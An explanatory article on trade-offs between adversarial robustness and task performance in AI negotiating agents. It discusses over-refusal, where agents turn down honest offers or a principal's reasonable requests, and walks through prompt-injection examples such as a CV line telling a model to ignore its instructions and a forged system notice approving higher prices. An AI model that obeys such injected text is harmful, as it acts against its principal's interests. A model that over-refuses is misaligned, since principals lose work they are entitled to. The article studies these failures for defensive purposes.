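# Trade-offs between adversarial robustness and task performance in AI agents

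## What is an adversarial counterparty, and what would it mean for robustness to cost performance?

An AI agent is an AI model, today usually a large language model, that takes actions over many steps on someone's behalf, such as searching a catalogue, sending an offer or paying an invoice. The person or firm whose interests it should serve is its principal. When the agent negotiates, it also faces a counterparty, the other side of the deal, which may be a human, a simple program or another AI agent. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) points to products that already work this way. Pine AI, where Li works, disputes bills over the phone for its users, and Google's "Ask for Me" calls small businesses to find out prices. An ordinary chatbot does well by helping whoever is talking to it, but Li and Shi argue that this habit is exactly wrong for an agent that talks to the other side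 of a deal.

An adversarial counterparty is one that gains by steering the agent into choices that harm its principal. Robustness is how little an agent's results worsen when a counterparty, or something the agent reads, is adversarial. Benign performance is how well the agent does a task when nobody is attacking it, and performance under attack is how well it does the same task when somebody is. Robustness may reduce benign performance if the suspicion that helps an agent resist cheating also keeps it from doing business with honest people. Whether this has to happen depends a good deal on how one defines "adversarial" and "cost".

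### A sale between $4 and $8

In most experiments, a negotiating agent writes a free-form message on each turn and picks an action from a fixed menu. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) lets the agent propose terms, accept, reject, share a document, ask the principal, escalate the dispute, end the talks or do nothing, for at most ten turns. The message can contain anything, but only the action is binding, so the software records a deal once the agent chooses "accept". Other designs are less structured. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a buyer agent and a seller agent talk, and a separate language model reads the conversation and decides whether the buyer has accepted, rejected or carried on haggling.

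Suppose a seller values a good at $4 and a buyer values it at $8. These are their reservation values, the worst price each could accept without being worse off than if they walked away. Both sides gain at any price between $4 and $8, and this range is called the zone of possible agreement. A party's surplus is what it gains from a deal compared with walking away, so at a price of $5 the seller's surplus is $1 and the buyer's is $3. The two surpluses always add up to $4, so each extra dollar for one side is a dollar less for the other. At $9 the seller gains $5 and the buyer loses $1, which makes it a loss-making deal for the buyer, who would have lost nothing by walking away.

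The zone can also be empty. If the buyer values the good at only $3, no price suits both sides. Rowe's *More Terms in Negotiation* explains that they will not settle unless one of them changes their limit. If neither does, a good agent closes no deal, so the number of deals is a poor measure of skill.

Reservation values depend on the alternatives. If another shop sells the same good for $6, the buyer's limit drops from $8 to $6, and paying $7 becomes a loss. A manipulator can therefore target the agent's beliefs about its alternatives as well as the price. A seller who falsely convinces the agent that the other shop has closed can sell at $7, and the agent will record the purchase as a gain. Manipulation can also hurt the agent without pushing it past its limit. If a seller talks a buyer with an $8 limit up from $5 to $7.90, the buyer still gains ten cents, but it loses $2.90 of the $3 it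 would have gained at the lower price.

### Three things called adversarial

The mildest behavior called adversarial is hard but honest bargaining. A seller who opens at $20, concedes ten cents at a time and doesn't reveal that it would accept $4 is a nuisance, but it doesn't lie. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) gives this role to some of its simulated negotiators, which hold out for more than their walk-away value and concede only after seeing evidence that the others are unlikely to offer more. An agent facing such a counterparty can keep bargaining or leave.

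Bluffing is a borderline case. A seller who would take $4 but says "I can't go below $7" is making a false statement. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* draws the line for lawyers at specific, verifiable claims. A stated settlement position ordinarily doesn't count as a statement of material fact, but misstating a cost figure goes beyond permissible posturing. By that standard, the seller's "I can't go below $7" is posturing, while falsely claiming "my supplier charged me $7" is a lie. Liu seems to draw a similar line, classifying a bluffed final offer as an economic tactic, like the lowball offer.

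Deception means getting the agent to act on something false. The falsehood may concern facts (an invented rival buyer) or the rules of the exchange ("this marketplace cancels any bid under $7"). In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) distinguish deception from persuasion, which also changes what the target does by changing its reasoning, but uses arguments and framings without lies. *Trilemma* (2026) defines deception by behaviour, without reference to intent, as a systematic attempt to cause another agent to believe a false proposition. This definition is useful because a language model's intent is hard to establish, although the word "attempt" still implies some intent. The natural defence is to check the claim, by looking up the marketplace's rules or asking for proof of the rival bid.

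In a prompt injection, someone adds text to material the agent reads and disguises it as an instruction to the agent. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave a simple example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one applicant has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. David C explains that this can work because a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from material to read. In the $4–$8 sale, the seller might make no argument about the good and instead end a message with a line formatted like a system notice, in which they claim that the buyer has approved any price up to $12 and tell the agent to accept now.

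These categories overlap. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks con artists use on people, and that detecting them then becomes as hard as detecting a lie. The forged $12 notice is both an injection and a lie about what the principal wants. Coercion also fits the scheme badly. A threat to flood the buyer's business with bad reviews goes beyond ordinary bargaining, unlike a threat to walk away, but it may be truthful. Smith and colleagues treat coercion as a separate category, defined as influence that works by threatening and imposing negative consequences.

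These distinctions matter mainly because researchers use the word "adversarial" inconsistently. The "adversarial personas" in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) include sellers who beg and sellers who hurl insults. An agent that holds its price against a begging seller might still obey a forged notice. The adversary in Sarker and colleagues' games, by contrast, secretly prefers that no agreement happens and passes off obstruction as principled bargaining. It does harm by preventing a deal, so an agent with a very firm limit makes its work easier.

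### Judging by the outcome

An adversarial counterparty can be defined by its effect on the agent, whatever the wording of its messages. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) uses "profit-driven red teaming", which improves an opponent by rewarding only the opponent's profit. The paper argues that adversarial behaviour is "defined by outcomes, not by surface form". On this definition, any strategy that reliably lowers the agent's payoffs counts as a successful adversary, including aggressive haggling if it works.

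This definition covers cases that someone reading the transcripts would miss. A polite message about a payment system delay may contain no suspicious phrase and still lead the buyer to pay $9. A filter for forged instructions would pass the message, but the loss would appear in the accounts. The definition also suits adaptive attackers, which keep changing their approach based on what works on a particular agent, because any list of known tricks will lag behind them.

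First, the outcome test misses failed attacks. If the seller sends the forged $12 notice and the agent ignores it and buys at $5, no harm has occurred, so by this test there was no successful adversary. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, discuss the same problem for AI systems that manipulate people. They distinguish process harm, which lies in the attempt to get around someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. Their moral argument for counting attempts rests on human autonomy and applies awkwardly, if at all, to software agents. Their practical argument is that testers can observe attempts before a system goes into use and that attempts may predict later harm. This argument carries over well enough, because a trick that fails against one agent may work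 against a later one.

An outcome test can also lead us to classify an honest seller as adversarial, for example when a buyer agent makes an arithmetic error and offers $9, producing a loss-making deal. Calling an outcome "worse" also requires a baseline. For loss-making deals, the baseline is walking away, which yields zero, but anyone who calls $7.90 a bad price has to say what the agent would have paid an ordinary seller. Some harm doesn't affect the price. An agent that buys the good for $5 but reveals its principal's medical diagnosis still earns a good surplus, which is why Liu records disclosures separately from the money.

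A definition based on the form of messages has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It covers failed attempts and can trigger a warning before the money is transferred, but it misses tactics nobody has listed and flags honest people who are in a hurry.

The outcome test is also limited because the result is known only after the deal. This suits an evaluator assessing results afterward, but gives little help to an agent in the middle of a negotiation, which has only messages and offers to go on. In Sarker and colleagues' games, the honest parties have to act without being able to determine directly whether a rejection is sabotage or comes from a demanding but honest counterpart.

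### Two ways to be wrong

An agent in that position can fall for manipulation, or it can make a wrongful refusal, which means turning down an honest offer, request or input that it should have accepted. Suppose the seller writes that the price is $7, that this is the last one in stock and that another buyer is coming at noon. If all of this is true, an agent that suspects a trick and leaves gives up $1 of its principal's surplus. If the seller invented the noon buyer, an agent that hurries to buy pays $7 for something it might have got for $5.

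*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) measures each of the two errors as a rate. Its agents travel to a destination in a simulated New York and take advice from strangers. Some strangers are helpful, and others try to route the agents past advertising billboards.

- Gullibility is the number of times an agent's next move follows an adversary's suggestion to visit a billboard, divided by the number of such suggestions.
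- Over-refusal is the number of times its next move departs from a fellow traveller's suggestion of a safe location, divided by the number of those suggestions.

The rate of being cheated is measured over encounters with cheats, and the rate of over-refusal over encounters with honest counterparties. A study that pits its agents only against cheats therefore cannot measure over-refusal, and an agent that trusts nobody will get a perfect score. Li and Shi make the same point about secrets, since an agent that refuses everything never leaks any. Their test therefore also includes reasonable requests from the principal, such as a summary of the principal's own notes, which an over-defensive agent may refuse.

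In the $4–$8 sale, refusing an honest seller costs the buyer at most $4, the whole surplus, while trusting a dishonest one can cost as much as the agent is authorized to spend. But honest sellers may be far more common than dishonest ones, so the smaller losses could add up, and they are easy to miss because forgone bargains don't appear in the accounts.

The same agent can make both mistakes, doubting the true story about the noon buyer and then obeying the forged notice. Making the agent more cautious, so that it needs more reassurance before it deals, reduces the second kind of error but increases the first. Better judgement can reduce both at once, because the agent is better able to tell honest counterparties from dishonest ones.

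### Three meanings of "trade-off"

The claim that robustness reduces performance may mean that a single agent earns less when it is set to be more cautious. For example, a buyer agent might estimate the chance that a seller is telling the truth and deal only when that chance is above some threshold. With a threshold of 50%, it closes many deals, including some with cheats. Raising the threshold to 95% avoids most of the cheats but also loses honest sellers. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) uses "trade-off" in this sense. It varies one safety threshold, on a monitor that blocks an agent's risky actions, to measure how usefulness changes with security.

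The claim may instead be about hardening, which is any change to an agent's prompt, training or surrounding software meant to make it more robust. The comparison is then between the same model before and after the change. Or the claim may be that, across different models, the more robust ones tend to earn less.

A chart in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026), a work on agents that research questions on a web seeded with false pages, has room for both of these last two senses. Each model appears as a circle before a defence and as a square after it, with an arrow between them. The arrow describes hardening, and the scatter of circles compares models. (The chart takes its usefulness scores from runs under attack, so even the arrows leave benign performance out.)

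Some invented numbers show how far apart the claims can be.

| Buyer agent | Earns per honest seller | Loses per dishonest seller |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, bold setting | $1.20 | $1.50 |
| Weaker model, cautious setting | $0.90 | $1.00 |
| Stronger model, bold setting | $2.00 | $0.60 |
| Stronger model, cautious setting | $1.70 | $0.20 |

Within either model, caution costs 30 cents per honest seller. Yet the stronger model earns more and loses less than the weaker one at both settings, so an observer with one data point per model would conclude that more robust models earn more. Both findings are correct. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, and *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* extends it to inferences from differences between people to changes within one person. For example, a person may make more mistakes when rushing, but it doesn't follow that quick people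 are careless. *On dueling multi-act arithmetic* therefore separates comparisons of experimental conditions, of individuals, and of how much each individual changed. If the most cautious model were also bad at arithmetic, an observer could make the opposite mistake and blame its low earnings on caution.

The effects of hardening and caution can be distinguished in a similar way. Suppose a developer hardens the stronger model in its bold setting, and it now earns $1.70 and loses $0.20. Earnings fell after hardening, but the cautious setting would have produced the same result without it. Suppose instead that the hardened model earns $2.00 and loses $0.20, perhaps because it now looks up the marketplace's rules before it acts on a claim about them. Then hardening has avoided the trade-off between earnings and losses that comes with the caution setting. Li and Shi describe the first case as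 moving along a frontier, the line of best attainable combinations, and the second as crossing it. A third developer might end up at $1.40 and $0.60, with lower earnings and no added protection. That result would reflect a clumsy prompt and wouldn't show how much performance must be given up for robustness.

Telling these cases apart requires the unhardened model's results at several levels of caution, not just its starting level. This caution curve is not enough on its own, because it holds the agent's judgement fixed, and good hardening might improve judgement. A principal deciding whether to tell its agent to be more careful needs the curve for that agent, which a ranking of twenty models with one score each does not provide.

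## Does resisting manipulation have to cost an agent profit?

Some protection doesn't reduce an agent's profit. In the $4–$8 sale, a buyer that knows its limit does better to walk away from any price above $8, whether the seller is honest or not. A rule that refuses every price above $8 therefore never turns down a deal worth having, so it doesn't lower benign performance. A developer can put the rule outside the language model, in a few lines of code that compare the price with the limit before any "accept" goes through, so that no message can get the agent to buy above its limit.

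The rule only keeps the buyer from losing money. It doesn't stop a seller from talking the price up to just under the limit, or from misleading the buyer about what the limit should be. The limit also has to account for everything at stake. A sale that loses $1 today may be worth making if it wins a customer who brings in $10 next month, but an agent whose limit is based only on today's sale will refuse it.

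Beyond this point the agent has to judge things it can't see. The goods may be worse than the seller says, the message may come from someone other than its apparent sender, and the marketplace rule the seller quotes may not exist. Refusing offers on suspicion now costs the agent profit, because some of the suspicious ones are honest.

### The market for lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, the economist George Akerlof (1970) worked out an extreme case of that loss. He imagined used cars whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But only the owner knows a car's quality. At a price of 1, owners sell only the cars with quality below 1. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 on average to a buyer, so no sensible buyer pays 1. Cutting the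 price to 0.75 doesn't help, because the owners of the better cars withdraw and the average quality drops to 0.375, worth about 0.56 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so no car sells.

Nobody cheats these buyers. They understand the market perfectly and refuse to buy for good reason. The whole loss, averaging half a unit per car, comes from their caution. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out as well as the money cheats take.

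The total collapse depends on the numbers. If buyers valued a car at more than twice its quality, they would pay 2 for a car of average quality 1, and every owner would sell. More generally, an agent that protects itself by offering less for everything will lose the sellers of high-quality goods first, so the goods still available to it are worse than before.

Akerlof also described remedies. A guarantee moves the risk from buyer to seller, and a brand name gives a disappointed customer a way to retaliate. In his best example, Indian village moneylenders charged 15, 25 or even 50% interest while big city banks' prime rates were between 6 and 10%. A middleman who borrowed in the city to lend in the village would tend to attract the worst borrowers and lose money. The moneylenders knew their neighbours, so they could lend safely where an outsider had to refuse. Verifying claims before paying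 is meant to give trading agents the same advantage.

### A break-even point

A short formula captures both kinds of loss. Suppose a share q of counterparties are adversaries. An honest counterparty offers a deal worth g to the principal, and the agent wrongly refuses a fraction f of these deals. An adversary tries for a deal that costs the principal L, and the attempt works on a fraction m of occasions. A refusal brings in nothing. Honest deals that go through then make up (1 − q)(1 − f) of all encounters and successful cheats make up qm, so the agent's expected payoff per encounter is

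(1 − q)(1 − f)g − q·m·L

Suppose an honest deal earns the principal $10 and a bad one loses $40. Before hardening, the agent refuses 2% of honest offers and falls for 30% of attacks. Afterwards it refuses 15% and falls for 5%. If a fraction q of counterparties are adversaries, hardening prevents an average loss of q × 0.25 × $40, or $10q, per offer and gives up an average honest profit of (1 − q) × 0.13 × $10, or $1.30(1 − q). These amounts are equal when q is about 11.5%, so the principal earns more with the unhardened agent if fewer than roughly one counterparty in nine is an adversary.

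That threshold depends considerably on the size of the possible loss. If a spending cap limits the loss from a bad deal to $10, adversaries must make up about 34% of counterparties before the same hardening increases profit. A cap can partly replace hardening, and it may cost less.

The formula's weakest assumption is that q is fixed. If the attacker receives the $40, an attempt earns him $12 on average against the original agent and $2 against the hardened one. If each attempt costs him $5, he will leave the hardened agent alone, and if honest traders take his place, it earns $8.50 per encounter. Under these assumptions, hardening pays once adversaries make up about 6% of the original agent's counterparties. But if an adaptive attacker finds a new trick that works on the hardened agent 30% of the time, the principal still has all the extra refusals and gets no protection in return.

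### Moving along the frontier and shifting it

In that example the hardened agent refuses more honest offers and falls for fewer attacks. It may have become warier without learning anything. A simple model can test this. Suppose the agent gives every counterparty a suspicion score and refuses anyone above a cutoff. Honest counterparties' scores form a bell curve, and adversaries' scores form another of the same width, centred higher. The further apart the two centres are, the better the agent's judgement. Lowering the cutoff raises f and reduces m. The pairs of f and m that the agent can reach by moving the cutoff form its frontier.

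An agent that refuses 2% of honest offers and falls for 30% of attacks must have its two curves about 2.6 standard deviations apart. If its owner lowers the cutoff until it refuses 15% of honest offers, without changing its judgement, it will fall for about 6% of attacks. The hardened agent fell for 5%. So on these assumptions, nearly all the improvement came from caution, and the owner could have achieved that much by lowering the cutoff alone.

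Suppose instead that the agent judges better because it starts to look up marketplace rules and ask for proof of rival bids, and that this moves the curves 3.5 standard deviations apart. At the old refusal rate of 2%, it now falls for about 7% of attacks. The three agents earn the following amounts per encounter:

| Share of adversaries | Original (f = 2%, m = 30%) | More cautious (f = 15%, m = 5%) | Better judgement (f = 2%, m = 7%) |
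|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $9.80 | $8.50 | $9.80 |
| 4% | $8.93 | $8.08 | $9.30 |
| 11.5% | $7.29 | $7.29 | $8.35 |
| 30% | $3.26 | $5.35 | $6.02 |

The agent with better judgement never earns less than the other two, although the table leaves out the time and fees its checks require. The choice between the other two depends on the share of counterparties that are adversaries. The original setting is close to the best this agent can do when that share is 4%, and the cautious setting is close to the best at 30%. Neither suits a market with 11.5% adversaries, where an intermediate setting that refuses 6% of honest offers and lets 15% of attacks succeed would earn about $7.60.

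Suspicion also has diminishing returns. Accepting 5% wrongful refusals instead of 2% cuts the success rate of attacks from 30% to about 18%, which increases profit once adversaries exceed about 6% of counterparties. Going from 15% to 18% cuts the success rate by little more than one percentage point, and increases profit only when adversaries exceed about 36%. A comparison of two settings can therefore make caution in general look unprofitable when only the excess caution was.

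### Rock, paper, scissors

Game theorists studied a related problem long before language models could negotiate. They asked how much a player should risk to exploit a weak opponent, mostly in zero-sum games, where one player's winnings are the other's losses.

In rock-paper-scissors for $1 a round, a player who picks each move at random a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But random play also only breaks even against a weak opponent. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average profit of 25 cents a round. However, an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round.

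A compromise is to play paper with weight λ and the equilibrium strategy the rest of the time. This earns 0.25λ if the opponent keeps favouring rock but loses λ if the opponent switches to scissors, so the potential loss is four times the hoped-for profit. A strategy's exploitability is the most that a perfect adversary could win against it beyond the game's fair value. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, proposed capping this at ε. A player may then use any model of the opponent, as long as its strategy is "ε-safe", meaning that it can't lose more than ε against anyone.

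Blending in paper is an inefficient use of that allowance. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced a better method, the restricted Nash response. The player assumes an opponent who must follow the model with probability p and is otherwise free to play whatever hurts the player most, then solves this modified game for an equilibrium. The player sets p higher when it trusts the model more.

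Against the opponent who favours rock, the best plan depends on the level of trust. Below two-thirds, it is to stay at equilibrium. Between two-thirds and eight-ninths, it is to play rock a third of the time, paper two-thirds and scissors never. Above eight-ninths, it is to play only paper. The middle plan earns about 17 cents a round and risks losing 33, while a simple blend with the same risk earns only 8. The middle plan earns more because it drops scissors, the worst reply to someone who likes rock, but it keeps enough rock to limit the loss if the opponent switches to scissors.

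Johanson and colleagues proved that, in zero-sum games generally, each restricted Nash response earns as much against the model as any strategy with the same exploitability. They then tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em, measuring winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750. A strategy designed purely to beat a weak program called A80 won 1,048 from it but lost to each of seven other programs, averaging −148 over all eight. The restricted response, with its exploitability held near 100, won 293 from A80 and averaged 46. A near-equilibrium program won only 41 from A80 but averaged 56.

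The careful counter-strategy gave up most of the profit from its target but still won seven times as much from it as the near-equilibrium program did. Its average result was slightly worse than that program's, though four of the seven restricted responses in the tournament beat the near-equilibrium average. Few experiments measure both sides of the trade-off in the same player, as these do. However, the profit here comes from beating a weak opponent, so it differs from a shopping agent's benign performance, which comes from dealing with an honest party.

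*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) checks safety more directly. In small card and dice games, a program watches its opponent until the statistics confirm a departure from equilibrium. It then computes a restricted response and the most that any opponent could make that exact strategy lose on average. It plays the strategy only if this loss is within a risk budget. A mistaken model of the opponent can therefore reduce the program's winnings but can't push its expected loss over the budget. Against one opponent in Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game, a response computed at 50% trust captured 46% of the maximum gain with 6% of the exploitability. A simple blend based on the same evidence overshot the risk budget by a factor of 13.6.

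The worst-case calculation is the main obstacle for an agent that bargains in free text. Li and Huang's program does this calculation by searching the complete game tree, but a conversation has no game tree that anyone could search.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

All these methods accept some risk. In *Safe opponent exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012) examined whether a player can exploit an opponent and still guarantee the game's value. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible but later disproved it, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023). It is possible when the opponent makes "gifts", which are strategies that aren't a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the player's, so the player gains from them without leaving equilibrium.

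Plain rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every reply to a player who picks each move a third of the time breaks even on average, including playing rock too often. To win the 25 cents from an opponent who overplays rock, an agent has to abandon that even mix and risk being exploited itself.

If the opponent also has a fourth move that loses to everything, the equilibrium player wins $1 whenever the opponent plays it. The player can put that dollar into a risk account and later stake it on a round of pure paper. If the opponent plays scissors in that round, the player loses the dollar and is back at the guaranteed value. The account should hold only what the opponent's mistakes were worth on average. It should exclude lucky wins at equilibrium, because luck evens out and staking those wins would put the guaranteed value at risk.

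A player who tolerates a small fixed loss can learn to exploit its opponents. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) studies repeated games and shows that, under a mild condition on the safe strategy, a player can keep its total shortfall against that strategy bounded however long the game lasts. At the same time, its average shortfall against the best single move shrinks towards zero, even if it sees only the results of its own moves. Over enough rounds, the loss per round from learning to exploit becomes negligible.

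### Why bargaining is different

Bargaining over a price between $4 and $8 is zero-sum only once both sides have decided to trade. Whether they trade at all matters to both, which undermines the theory in several ways.

Outside zero-sum games, the most harmful opponent and a selfish opponent can behave differently. Suppose a buyer will pay at most $8. A seller who wants to hurt the buyer as much as possible refuses to sell, even though he loses his own profit, while a selfish seller tries to sell at $7.99. In rock-paper-scissors the two would play identically, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, show that outside zero-sum games the payoff a player can guarantee may be lower than what it would get in any equilibrium. An agent that prepares for the worst case may then be preparing for an opponent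 it will rarely meet.

For the buyer who knows its limit is $8, the guaranteed profit is zero, because any seller can walk away. Every strategy that never pays more than $8 meets that guarantee, including that of a buyer who believes every sob story and always pays $7.99. Worst-case safety in bargaining therefore only requires refusing loss-making deals, which costs no profit, and it doesn't protect the buyer's share of the surplus. Damer and Gini point out more generally that if the opponent has a move that hurts the player whatever the player does, a limit on the worst-case loss no longer restricts the player's choice.

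Restricted Nash responses can also lower a player's score here. In Damer and Gini's examples, putting more trust in a prediction sometimes did so even when the prediction was right, because it shifted the altered game to a different equilibrium. In their remedy, the player sets a weight for how likely the opponent is to follow the prediction and assumes that the opponent will otherwise pursue its own interest. The player separately caps its loss against a malicious opponent.

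The loss from perfect safety is clearest in games where players can gain by cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which each player gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 1. A player can guarantee 0.25 per round only by always defecting, which means giving up two-thirds of what each player would earn if both cooperated.

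Roman and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable but mild. They treat the acceptable loss like an investor's risk capital. Suppose a player is willing to lose 0.01. Cooperating against a defector loses 0.25, so the player can cooperate 4% of the time. If the partner cooperates at the same rate, the player gains an average of 0.02 over the safe amount and now has 0.03 to risk. That allows 12% cooperation in the next round, then 36%, and full cooperation in the fourth. If the partner turns out to be a fraud at any stage, the player's expected loss over the whole relationship is still at most 0.01.

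A firm that places a small trial order with a new supplier, then funds larger orders from the profits, does much the same. The method works only if the agent deals repeatedly with a partner it can recognise, so it doesn't help with a single purchase from a stranger. A cheat who can come back under a new name will collect the first stake each time.

### The quarrel over image classifiers

Machine-learning researchers have debated the same question about image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier change its answer by altering a photograph's pixels too slightly for people to notice. Training on such altered images makes a classifier more robust, but often less accurate on ordinary ones. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this trade-off may be inherent, and proved that it exists in a simple setting.

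*Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) gives a numerical version of the example. The task is to guess whether a hidden label is +1 or −1. One strong clue matches the label 90% of the time. There are also many weak clues, say 10,000. Each is a noisy number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.1 when the label is +1 and −0.1 when it is −1. A single weak clue is right about 54% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 is almost never wrong, so an accurate classifier will rely on the weak clues.

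An attacker who shifts every clue by 0.2, a small change next to the noise, moves the average of the weak clues to the wrong side of zero, and the accurate classifier gets almost everything wrong. The strong clue is +1 or −1, so it keeps its sign, and a classifier that uses only that clue scores 90% with or without the attack. Robustness therefore lowers accuracy by about ten points when there is no attack. Using the weak clues more cleverly doesn't avoid this loss, because the attacker can make them indicate either class.

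Evidence from real classifiers also seemed to show a trade-off. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 models and fitted curves to the best combinations of accuracy and robustness. On one curve, the distortion needed to fool a model falls by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. Because this compares different models, it can't establish how much accuracy any one of them would lose by being made more robust.

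Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, disputed that the conflict was inevitable. In the standard image collections they examined, pictures of different things differ by more than the attacks can change them, so a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust. They attributed the observed losses to training methods and called for methods that combine smooth responses to small changes with better performance on new images. Their argument doesn't refute the proof by Tsipras and colleagues, which concerns data where the clues overlap. The remaining question is which kind of data a given task has.

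Later work hasn't settled on one answer. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023), a review, reports that training against attacks may raise accuracy when data are scarce but is likely to lower it when data are plentiful. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) still describes a trade-off as typical. Some of the confusion comes from definitions. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) points out that if disturbances flip more than half of a two-way classifier's answers, making it more accurate on clean inputs makes it less accurate on disturbed ones, because the flips then make more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

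*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) offers the most useful explanation for agents by tracing the trade-off to shortcuts, which are patterns that predict well in the training environment but fail when circumstances change. Using a shortcut improves a model's ordinary accuracy but makes it less robust. For example, a buyer agent uses a shortcut when it treats "last one in stock" as a sign of scarcity. The phrase is informative when sellers are honest, but a dishonest seller can easily write it too. A delivery record or a deposit held by a third party is a stronger clue because it is harder to fake.

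The analogy also fails in other ways. The image attacker is limited to tiny changes that don't change the right answer, while a counterparty can write anything, and an honest message can legitimately change what the agent should do. A classifier must also answer from the image it is given, whereas an agent can ask a question, look something up, place a small order or leave. Each of these can improve the agent's judgement, but each has a cost.

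Agents also can't always count on the separation that Yang and colleagues found in images. An agent can easily tell a forged instruction from a real one if its principal's instructions arrive through a channel the seller can't write to. But an honest seller and a liar can send the same message, such as "another buyer is coming at noon." Training on messages alone can't teach the agent to tell the two apart, so it has to find other evidence or accept that it will sometimes believe a liar or doubt an honest seller.

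## How are robustness and performance measured together?

Experiments can test whether hardening has improved an agent's judgement or only made it warier, but the answer depends a good deal on what the experimenter measures. Unlike a real trader, the experimenter assigns both sides' reservation values, and so knows what every deal was worth and whether a deal was possible at all. Wang and colleagues use this to calculate each result directly from the final price or bid, so nobody has to read the transcript and decide whether the agent was cheated.

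### Eight measures

| Measure | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean surplus | Average gain over all encounters, counting no deal as zero | Whether the gains are steady or a mix of big wins and big losses |
| Share of surplus captured | The agent's gain divided by the total gain available to both sides | How much money is at stake |
| Agreement rate | Share of encounters that end in a deal, among those where both sides could gain | The price |
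| Loss-making deal rate | Share of encounters that end in a deal worse than walking away | The size of the loss, and bad prices just inside the limit |
| Attack success rate | Share of attacks that achieve the attacker's aim | How the agent treats honest counterparties |
| Benign performance | Results when nobody is attacking | How the agent copes with an attack |
| Performance under attack | Results at the same task during an attack | Whether a low score comes from the attack or from a lack of skill |
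| Wrongful refusal rate | Share of honest, acceptable offers that the agent turns down | What the lost deals were worth |

Mean surplus is the closest measure of what a principal wants, but it depends on how the experimenter treats failed talks. In the $4–$8 sale, suppose an easygoing buyer completes all ten purchases at $6, while a stubborn one completes only four of ten at $4.50. If failed talks count as zero, the easygoing buyer averages $2 and the stubborn one $1.40. If the experimenter averages only completed deals, the stubborn buyer scores $3.50 and looks like a much better negotiator. Wang and colleagues exclude episodes in which an agent's reply doesn't match any valid action. That makes sense in a study of manipulation, but if a hardening prompt caused more garbled replies, the agent's score wouldn't reflect the deals lost that way.

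It also matters whose surplus the experimenter reports. In one of Wang and colleagues' games, two players split 100 units and each needs 30 to break even, so a completed deal creates a joint gain of 40. An attacker playing against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 39.10 on average, while GPT-5.2 lost 13.10. From the attacker's figure alone, GPT-5.2 would seem to have roughly broken even, since 39.10 is close to the joint gain of 40. But the two figures add up to 26, which is what 13 deals in 20 episodes would produce. GPT-5.2 must therefore have lost about 20 units per deal, and its average loss per episode was smaller only because about a third of the talks ended without a deal.

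The share of surplus captured normally lies between 0 and 100%, but manipulation can push it outside that range. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller OpenAI model, the attacker gained 65 units while the model lost 25, so the attacker captured 163% of the 40-unit joint gain.

The loss-making deal rate doesn't work for every kind of trade. In a sealed-bid auction, a manipulator might persuade a rival to bid almost nothing and then win the item cheaply. The rival pays nothing, so it makes no loss. Wang and colleagues therefore use a different measure for their auction, where the item is worth 30 to both bidders. They count an episode as severe if the attacker gains at least 25, which means winning with a bid of 5 or less. They found no such episodes after hardening, though a win with a bid of 6 wouldn't have counted.

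Whether an attack counts as successful depends on what the experimenter thinks the attacker wants. For example, a buyer agent might thank the seller for a forged notice approving any price up to $12 and then pay $5. The attack succeeded if the criterion is whether the agent appeared to believe the notice, but failed if the criterion is whether it paid more. Wrongful refusals are best counted at the end of an encounter, because a buyer who rejects an honest offer of $7 may be holding out for a better price and get the good for $6 two turns later.

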